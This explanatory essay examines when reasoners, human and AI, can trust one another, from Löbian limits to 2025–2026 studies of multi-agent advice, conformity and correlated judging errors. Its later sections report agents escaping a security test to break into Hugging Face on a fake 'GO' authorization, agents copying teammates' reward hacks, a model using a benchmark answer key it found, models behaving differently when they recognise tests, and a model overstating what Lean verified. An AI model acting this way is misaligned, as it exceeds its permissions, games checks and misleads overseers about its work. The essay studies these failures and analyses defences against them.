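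The people who trust A know that G always finishes, which A can't tell them, but they aren't better reasoners. Their proof assumes that A is accurate, and they are entitled to assume this only if their trust is well founded. If A could give conditional answers, it could safely say "if I am accurate, G always finishes." It can't drop the "if," because certifying G would make the certificate false. The proof system S was in much the same position when it could not prove itself sound.

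Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result is a worst case. By their definition, a system that solved every open problem in mathematics but could not answer this one question about itself would fall short of human-level reasoning. Developers could train a new version of A to certify G, but there would be another program that the new version could not certify. A similar result holds for programs with a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program that A needs almost T steps to determine will not finish within T steps, though people who trust A can prove this easily.

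Few people assume that any source is perfectly accurate, so the result would matter more if it covered degrees of trust. Panigrahy and Sharan extend it to systems calibrated within 0.25, meaning that when a system answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. For any such system that always finishes its own calculations, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it.

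This standard is much stricter than ordinary calibration because it applies to every program separately. A program that makes no random choices either halts or doesn't, so its chance of halting is 1 or 0. The system therefore must not answer "halts" with probability 0.6 for such a program, since 0.6 is more than 0.25 from both.

The extended theorem therefore has little bearing on a source that is right 99% of the time overall. Someone who trusts A to that extent can't prove that G always finishes, because one of A's certificates might be wrong and G might encounter it. Without that proof, she loses her advantage over A, and the contradiction between trust and human-level reasoning no longer arises.

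### Do people escape these limits?

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that people are not subject to Gödel's limits, because they can see that a system's unprovable sentence is true. Panigrahy and Sharan cite the usual objection, that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, and do not make the claim themselves. C. H. Whiteley responded to Lucas with a sentence to the effect that Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everyone else can see that it is true, because the sentence is about him and not because they are cleverer than he is.

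People avoid the Löbian obstacle mainly by not requiring proof that their equals are always right. An author may believe every statement in her book and still write in the preface that it must contain some mistakes. She does not think that all her own beliefs are true, so she has no reason to demand that a colleague be right about everything. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes roughly this point about the definition of trust. The computer in the chemical plant acts on proofs in S without having proved that S is sound, and it could rely on a successor in the same way. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that S is sound, and if S is unsound, both computers will go wrong.

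Mathematicians are in the same position. If Lean's logic is consistent, they can't prove that within the logic itself. They can prove the consistency of a weaker system from a stronger one, as they prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic in set theory, but then they have to trust set theory. They trust it partly because no one has found a contradiction in a century of use, which is the kind of evidence a logical inductor learns from.

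Trusting a reasoner without proof carries some risk of error, and the risk adds up over a chain of approvals as it does over the contributions to a joint article. If each generation of AI systems approves the next, and each approval has an independent 0.1% chance of letting through an unsafe system, the chance that a thousand approvals in a row are all sound is only about 37%. Researchers who worried about systems that rewrite themselves many times wanted proofs for this reason. In science, a mistaken colleague usually does limited harm, because others can find the error later and stop relying on her, but a successor that already controls the chemical plant may be harder to replace.

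## How well do AI systems judge what other AI systems tell them?

AI systems increasingly act on what other AI systems write, for instance when several work on the same program. None of them can prove that the others reason soundly, so each has to check what it reads for error and deceit, as people do.

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models take account of a speaker's motives. The main experiment reused the stories about credit cards, houses and medicine from the human studies, with the same human speakers and incentives. Each language model judged the recommendations and rated each speaker's trustworthiness and the value of each incentive. Wu and colleagues entered those ratings into the Bayesian model of an ideal hearer and compared its predictions with the language model's judgments.

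| Language model | Correlation with the Bayesian model |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 |
| o1 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 |
| Three small open models | 0.29 to 0.61 |

The systems that reason at length before answering (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the other large ones. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation directly, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received it. Because the predictions start from each system's own ratings, a high correlation shows only that the system is consistent, so one that trusted swindlers and distrusted doctors could still score well.

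Wu and colleagues then gave three of the models 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The fall probably exaggerates the problem, because every channel had a sponsor, so the speakers differed much less than a romantic partner with no bonus and a stranger with a $1,000 bonus. The transcripts also contained information about the products, which a sensible judge would use. But the instruction would not have helped if the models had already been giving motives enough weight.

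A language model heard from another AI system in only one of the experiments. GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both sides of a game in which the second player could revise an estimate after seeing the first player's number. Both models moved further toward a number they had secretly observed than toward one offered as advice, which is sensible when the adviser may be a rival. When they reasoned step by step, though, they moved more than 60% of the way toward the first player's number in three of four cases, compared with about 35% for people in the original study.

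### Advice from another AI system

*Under the Influence* reports a more realistic test, in which GPT-5 advised six models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The six models had to find a safe download among infected websites, choose the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, or pick the code change that repaired a security flaw. The adviser knew the right answer and was instructed either to help or to mislead.

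Without advice, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. A model's success without advice did not reliably predict how well it did against a malicious adviser. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success by 75 percentage points on website tasks and 10 on coding tasks, though the 75-point figure is very rough because there were only four website tasks.

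When asked, the models could often tell good advice from bad. In another version of the experiment, they estimated the value of the recommended action on a scale from −1 to 1, and every model's average estimate was positive for good advice and negative for malicious advice. The proposed remedy uses these estimates to track how useful the adviser has been, and the model follows the advice only when the adviser seems better than the model itself. This reversed most of the loss caused by malicious advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice.

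In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found a similar gap between what models can detect and what they do about it. Six models read a workplace conversation in which four people gave different estimates of a quantity, and each model then gave its own estimate. In one condition, an analyst supported his figure with a statistic that could not be right. For example, he reported a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points for a survey of 2,400 customers, when it should have been about 1.7.

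All six models found the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review that claim alone. But in the conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the analyst nearly the same weight whether his statistics were impossible (0.67) or valid (0.68). Across all the models, when the analyst added impossible statistics to a plausible method, he gained about 74% as much influence as when he added valid ones. Some models noted the problem in their written reasoning but still relied on him.

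Telling Opus 4.5 to check the statistics seems to have made it more selective, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce only blanket skepticism in models. The weight it gave impossible statistics fell by 0.24, while the weight it gave valid ones fell by 0.05. The other models were less selective, and some trusted the impossible figures more when given a list of the exact checks to make.

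### Giving up a right answer

A model may also abandon its correct answer because other systems disagree. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered questions alone, then again after seeing answers that the experimenters had written but attributed to other models. The table shows how often a model replaced its correct answer with the group's wrong one.

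| What the other models said | General knowledge | Hard science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Four gave the same wrong answer | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Four gave it with a one-line reason | 25% | 55% | 74% |
| Four gave it and claimed to be certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |

The group was less persuasive when it claimed to be certain, whereas people tend to give confident advisers too much weight. Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. But of the general-knowledge answers that a model had kept when one dissenter disagreed, it still abandoned 15% when four did.

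Conformity isn't always a mistake. The models answered only about 9% of the recall questions correctly by themselves, so almost any group would have been more reliable than they were. When the group was right, they accepted its answer to 94% of the recall questions they had got wrong, and they would have corrected few of these alone.

Hussain and Nielbo found that prompts meant to make models stand firm also make them reject more valid corrections. On general knowledge questions, a prompt called Reflection made models 7.9 percentage points more likely to keep a right answer when the group was wrong, but 15.3 points more likely to reject a correction when the group was right. If a model is right on 75% of questions and its errors are independent of the group's, these figures imply that Reflection improves its accuracy only when the group is right less than about 61% of the time. Reflection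 would therefore lower the model's accuracy if the group were as accurate as the model.

Having models work through the question first was more effective, at least in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can derive the answer. Models kept 7.2 more right answers in every hundred and accepted 9.6 more corrections. A derivation gives the model evidence that doesn't come from the group, so it can tell which groups to resist. In subjects that depend on recall, working through the question first made no clear difference to either figure.

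Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, draw a gloomier conclusion from tests of four small models. The models abandoned 16% of their right answers when the group was divided and 63% when six agents agreed on a wrong answer. They corrected 33% of their wrong answers when the group was divided and only 52% when six agents agreed on the right one. But the baseline already favored the truth, because half of the divided group had given the right answer and the rest had each given a different wrong one. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, was about as easy to correct as to mislead because it nearly always followed the group. It abandoned 96% of its right answers when the whole group was wrong and corrected 98% of its wrong ones when the whole group was right.

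The most capable models conform to a group's answer too, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. The models moved mainly toward answers close to their own and barely toward distant ones, so someone trying to mislead them might do better with a series of small, plausible steps.

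An AI agent may give in to a group without being convinced. *Silent Dissent* (2026) searched inside four models for traces of the premise behind their original answer. In Qwen3.6-27B, the trace was 45% as strong in agents that had given in as in agents whose companions had agreed with them. In Llama, which gave in 90% of the time, it was only 6% as strong. But in both models, merely mentioning a rival premise weakened the trace about as much as giving in did, so a faint trace is poor evidence that the group has convinced an agent.

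### Do models prefer their own kind?

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether models answer differently when told who the other participants are. Twelve open-weight models answered questions after seven participants had all given the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabeled, 17.4% when they were labeled as AI assistants and 11.8% when they were labeled as human. The rates for human and unlabeled participants were not clearly different.

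A meaningless label had a larger effect. Models that the experimenters assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from Group Blue and 4.2% of the time when it came from Group Green. They were right to resist Green's answer, but they did so because of the label rather than by judging the answer. When one member of the other group gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong answer even more often. These effects mostly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step, and conformity to an unlabeled group halved to 6.7%.

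These models therefore have a real but small preference for speakers labeled as AI, at least when the answers are wrong. A model might also favor unlabeled text that it or a similar model wrote, but testing that would require texts of equal quality from different authors.

### Pooling what each agent knows

Unlike the conformity experiments, where the group could offer only its answer, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave each agent a different piece of the evidence. Three agents traded shares in a "yes" answer to a question, and the share price served as a probability, as it does for a logical inductor. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in a certain country would exceed a million. Together the agents always had enough information to be certain of the answer.

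Galanis ran 3,500 markets with eight models in January 2026 and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price came within 0.1 of the truth. The "January" figures cover only the four most capable of that month's twelve teams.

| Version | The share pays if | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | 66% | 81% |
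| Medium | All three are yes (one was no) | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes (all were) | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes (all three were) | 22% | 17% |

In the first three versions, each agent saw one signal. In the very hard version, each saw the two signals belonging to the others but not its own, and perfect reasoners would proceed as follows:

1. Agent 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are both yes. The answer depends on signal 1, so it sets the price at 0.5. If signals 2 and 3 had both been no, it would have set the price at 0, so the others learn that at least one of them is yes.
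2. Agent 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are yes and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been no, agent 2 could have inferred from step 1 that signal 2 was yes. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to 0 or 1.
3. Agent 3 can therefore infer that signal 3 is yes. Since it sees that the other two are also yes, it should move the price to 0.

Agent 3 has to learn from a price that did not move, much as Bob learned from Alice when she repeated "one third." In two-thirds of the April markets of this kind, the final price was close to 0.5. In 10%, the price strongly favored the wrong answer, compared with 30% across all the January teams. So the newer models made this serious error much less often, but they were no better at finding the answer. People in similar experiments also tend to fail when they need more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

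The design also lets us compare trading with a simple vote. If each agent had voted on its own signal in the easy and medium versions, all three would have been right, so trading could add little, though a market that stopped at 0.75 in the easy version also favored the right answer. In the hard version, each agent alone would put the chance of yes at one in four, so all three would vote no and be wrong. The April agents got that version right about half the time, so they must have learned something from one another's trades. In the very hard version, a vote would be no better than chance.

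In some markets, the agents could also post public comments. These did not improve accuracy, although the agents could have solved every version immediately by stating their signals. The agents were competing for profit, so they had a reason to withhold information. Their public comments averaged 40 words, compared with 84 for their private notes. They revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds, even when they knew the market would last nine rounds. Agents that share a goal might exchange information much better.

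### Copying a teammate's cheat

*Under the Influence* also describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another then wrote "GO" on the agents' shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code, apparently accepting a false claim about what it was allowed to do.

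*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a related problem in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, along with instructions not to tailor its code to the tests and to report any problem it could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code.

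Among agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. When a teammate's cheat appeared in the record labeled "accepted," 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also raised the rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An agent can copy a cheat without believing anything false. It sees a method in its teammate's code and can check it by running the tests. The method alone had some effect, since most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it "rejected." In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

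The label also implies that the system accepts such work. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests led 30 of 68 to cheat, although they had seen no cheat to copy. Agents therefore seem to have taken acceptance as permission, even though a rule plainly forbade cheating.

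Some models may also have copied because they thought the test was right. Adding a note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% in gpt-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% in gpt-5.6-luna. So mistaken belief can explain at most a small part of gpt-5.6-luna's copying.

Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. The difference could reflect a preference for AI-written work, but the two kinds of code may also have differed in other ways.

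Honest teammates could reduce cheating if they gave warnings early. When one agent in a team of six had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed a cheat labeled as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test.

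### How much depends on the model?

Galanis offers the clearest comparison between generations, because both groups of models played the same game. The later models pooled information better when the reasoning was short, but not in the hardest version. The evidence on motives is harder to compare, because the experiments with malicious advisers came several generations after GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used different tasks. The newer models could still act on bad advice when nobody asked them about it, even though they could recognize it as bad when asked, so this weakness has persisted for several generations.

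Size and general ability don't reliably predict whether an AI system will resist bad influence from other systems. Among Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models, the more accurate ones were better at resisting a group that was wrong, but the larger ones were not. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna copied a single accepted cheat more often than the much older gpt-4.1, and gpt-5.6-terra did so less often than either. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and Vaid suggests that differences in training may be part of the reason. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular system can resist bad influence will have to test it on the kind of work it will do, with the kind of messages it will receive.

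## Which human grounds for trust hold between AI systems?

People who rely on each other usually do so because they reason in similar ways, know something of each other's records, have reputations to protect, and can guess what the other wants. Each of these grounds assumes something about the other mind, and AI systems fit some of the assumptions better than people do and others hardly at all.

### Copies of the same system

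Two copies of one language model are more alike than any two people. The self-trust and shared-standards arguments both depend on similarity, so they should apply to copies if they apply to anyone. For example, if two copies each read half of a long file, each can adopt the other's conclusions, because it would probably have reached them itself from the same pages.

Copies of the same model can still have different aims. In the experiments on malicious advice, GPT-5 helped or misled other models depending on its instructions. A copy that hasn't seen another copy's instructions has good evidence of how well the other copy reasons, but not of what that copy is trying to achieve.

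Copies also make poor checks on each other. Suppose two sources each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Half the time the second repeats the first's answer, and the rest of the time its errors are independent of the first's.

| | Second repeats the first | Second answers independently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 | 0.855 |
| Both wrong | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 | 0.055 |

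When the sources agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.855/0.91). That figure would be about 99% if their errors were always independent, and 90%, the same as for one source alone, if the second always repeated the first.

Models have trouble catching their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each one. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models'. *PROVE* (2026), which used the same kind of question, found that every model did worst when checking its own answers.

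A copy of an AI system can still usefully check the original's work if it has something the original lacked. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a copy can compare several attempts at a task, focus on one claim, and look up a source or redo a calculation. It will still miss a mistake in any claim it doesn't pick out to check.

### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so asking a second one may not be an independent check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies.

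In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They also found that models acting as judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but that model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. It marked 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers correct, and Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions.

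Researchers often convert shared errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, they count as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The two sources in the example have a correlation of 0.5, so they count as 1.33. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to models judging how pairs of sentences relate, and *SynthAVE* (2026) applied it to models labeling products. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses.

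| Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Choosing models from different companies didn't make their judgments more independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The Gemini models were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Based on these figures, when two of them agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If their judgments were independent, they would be right more than 99% of the time.

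People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent judges on the same sentences. The estimate is rough because it uses pooled labels rather than tracking individual annotators. The models' unanimous verdicts differed from the majority of 100 people 9.1% of the time, but many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these differences may not be errors.

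Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation among the best models. Suppose two judges have independent errors and are each right 95% of the time, but 3% of the key is wrong. Both will usually be marked wrong on the faulty questions. Each will appear right 92% of the time, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33. This is more than half of the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured, but it leaves a good deal unexplained.

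*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between models can be a strong signal. It describes six cases in which four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In two of them, the answer was correct but in a format that the grader didn't recognize. In another, however, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. The models shared a habit of using that unit, so their agreement was no evidence that it was the right one for the question.

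Some judges make more independent errors, but they may not be good judges. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% without help from other models.

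In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest a way to look for independence between models without an answer key. They measured how much two models' writing has in common by how well a compression program shrinks the two texts together. Pairs with less in common shared fewer errors on all ten benchmarks. The association was weak (an average correlation of −0.22), so the measure is better for choosing between checkers than for estimating how independent they are.

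### Records and tests

AI systems have a clear advantage over people in establishing track records. Showing that an error rate is very low takes a very long record. Few surgeons could supply one for a single kind of decision, but a language model can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon. Its record also applies to every copy of the same version with the same instructions and tools, whereas one surgeon's record is little evidence about another's.

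The record becomes much less useful when the developer updates the model, and testers have to repeat at least some of their work. A more serious problem is that a capable system, unlike a thermometer, may behave differently when it is being tested. Demski points out that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. An agent that has been honest in a thousand small transactions may be waiting to cheat in a large one.

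Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to sort 746 records of conversations and tasks into tests and real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. These results show that models can recognize tests when asked, but don't show whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

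Some AI models act on the belief that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that its questions came from a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it. The paper also cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers inserted such reasoning.

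*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The forum post *models may behave worse when eval aware* argues that the effect depends on what a model thinks the test is for. Testers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every score.

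The correction for the effect of being tested can be large. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of tests but 25% of the time in real use, because being in a test lowers its rate by 20 percentage points. They also prove that an average over test-like and realistic situations can't reveal this difference, since a model that behaves well in every test and never in real use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

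Testers can get around the proof by scoring the two kinds of situation separately, but it is hard to create realistic situations that the model won't recognize as tests. They can instead check a random sample of the model's real work, though a patient agent could still behave well until it had one especially good opportunity to misbehave.

Demski now models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as a second, and asks when the first should trust the second. The forum post *what comes with cheap math* describes a project of this kind and takes its standard of trustworthiness from *Deference Done Better*, the paper that introduced Total Trust. According to the post, the model ignores self-fulfilling predictions and leaves many other gaps between the results and reality. Claude produced much of the mathematics and checked it in Lean, but sometimes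 claimed much more than Lean had verified.

### A good name and something to lose

A human adviser who cheats a client may lose business for years if she can't change her name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can change its identity. The agent either keeps working honestly or steals as much as it can from its clients once and starts again with a poor reputation or a new identity. It does better by staying honest only if it would lose more by starting again than it could steal.

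Suppose an established agent earns $100 a week, a new one earns $20 a week, and a good reputation takes 20 weeks to build. Starting again costs the agent 20 × $80, or $1,600, so stealing becomes profitable once clients entrust it with more than that. A better reputation makes this more likely because it attracts more money. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring agents to put down a deposit and lose it if they cheat. If clients entrust the agent with $5,000, a deposit of more than $3,400 would make theft unprofitable. But deposits also make honest work more expensive, and someone has to establish that the agent cheated.

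Developers have begun to build identity and reputation systems for agents. They proposed one standard, ERC-8004, in August 2025 and launched it in January 2026. It lets anyone register or rate an agent on blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains up to May 2026.

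| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The system forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open other accounts and use those to rate the agents. Posing as many people is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues identified fake reviewers from signs of coordination, so they may have flagged some genuine reviewers. Owners can also transfer an agent's identity, and the buyer of a well-rated identity may run different software under it.

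*Anduin* (2026) proposes calculating ratings from payments that agents have already made, which puts a provable minimum on the cost of a Sybil attack. This should stop people from faking reputations for less than a cent. However, a payment shows only that a customer bought something, not that the work was good.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a human who answers for it. Other agents could then see when a hundred reviewers belong to one person, and the victims of fraud would know whom to sue. But the threat of punishment would only be a reason to trust the owner, and the owner may not know what the agent will do. The owner could also earn good ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheap one and keep the ratings. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), there is still no systematic way to link the responsible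 user, the agent's code and the means of holding someone to account.

Penalties can work on an agent that feels no shame, but only if they change what it does. In Vaid's experiments, most agents still copied a cheat after reading that the cheater had been penalized.

### Looking inside

People can only infer what others think, but one AI system could in principle inspect another's code, internal activity and written reasoning.

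The computer in the chemical plant could learn its successor's rule by reading the program. A language model's code is much less informative, because the model's behavior depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet translate those numbers into a complete list of rules. Cryptography and secure hardware could still prove which model produced an answer, so the owner couldn't secretly switch models and the model's test record would apply to the agent doing the work. ERC-8004 includes a registry for such proofs, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed use of it on the main networks.

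Vishwarupe and colleagues report that an Anthropic tool that describes a model's internal activity in words found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the study. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to steer it away from saying that it was being tested. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave.

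Some methods examine a model's internals for signs of a particular kind of thought, such as recognition that it is being tested. No psychologist can do anything similar to a colleague's brain. But these methods look for only one kind of thought at a time, and finding no sign of test recognition doesn't show that a model is honest. They also require access to the model's internals, which companies usually keep to themselves, so an agent from one company can't normally inspect an agent from another.

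Written reasoning is easier to read but leaves things out. Li and colleagues treat it as giving only a lower bound on how often models recognize tests. They cite evidence that models that don't reason at length mention that they are being tested less than 1% of the time, yet don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of it. A written plan to cheat is therefore good evidence against a model, as a confession would be, but a model that writes nothing suspicious may still cheat.

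Another approach is to question the other system without looking inside it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets the requirement that if a model does the questioning, its chance of accepting a false claim must stay below some limit whatever strategy the other system uses. A low average error rate isn't enough, because models that judge answers tend to favor long ones and their own writing, and a deceiver could exploit that.

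Inspection tools can have faults too. *Perhaps it is more important to trust the people*, a blog post about software, argues that any check depends on trusting whatever it is built on. If the same model wrote both the inspection tool and the code it inspects, both may contain the same mistake.

### Could machines have better grounds than people?

People know little about those they trust, and they detect lies barely better than chance. A patient can't find out whether a drug company's bonus would sway her surgeon by giving him last year's cases, erasing his memory, and giving him the same cases again with the bonus on offer. A tester can run this experiment on an AI system thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. A buyer who can also confirm that the tested version is the one doing the work knows more about its habits than most patients know about their surgeons'.

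A skeptic can reply that people know a great deal about one another before any testing starts. An airline passenger has never seen the pilot's record, but she knows that the pilot would die in a crash too and almost certainly wants to live. She also knows roughly how fear, affection and pride affect people, so she can guess how a stranger will behave in an untested situation. An AI system may have nothing to lose in a crash, and its good behavior in one setting is weaker evidence of how it will behave in another than a person's would be.

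Shared nature and shared stakes are limited grounds for trust. Madoff had the same human nature as his clients, and a pilot who wants to live can still misread an instrument. Likeness also can't fully explain why people trust each other, because two copies of a model are more alike than any two people. People also have thousands of years of experience with one kind of mind, including how it tends to go wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with a model released last month, including another copy of that model.

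The case for trust between AI systems is stronger for competence than for honesty. A model can hide an ability during a test, but it can't solve problems beyond its ability unless it finds the answers somewhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Honesty is easier to fake, because a dishonest model that recognizes every test can behave exactly as an honest one would.
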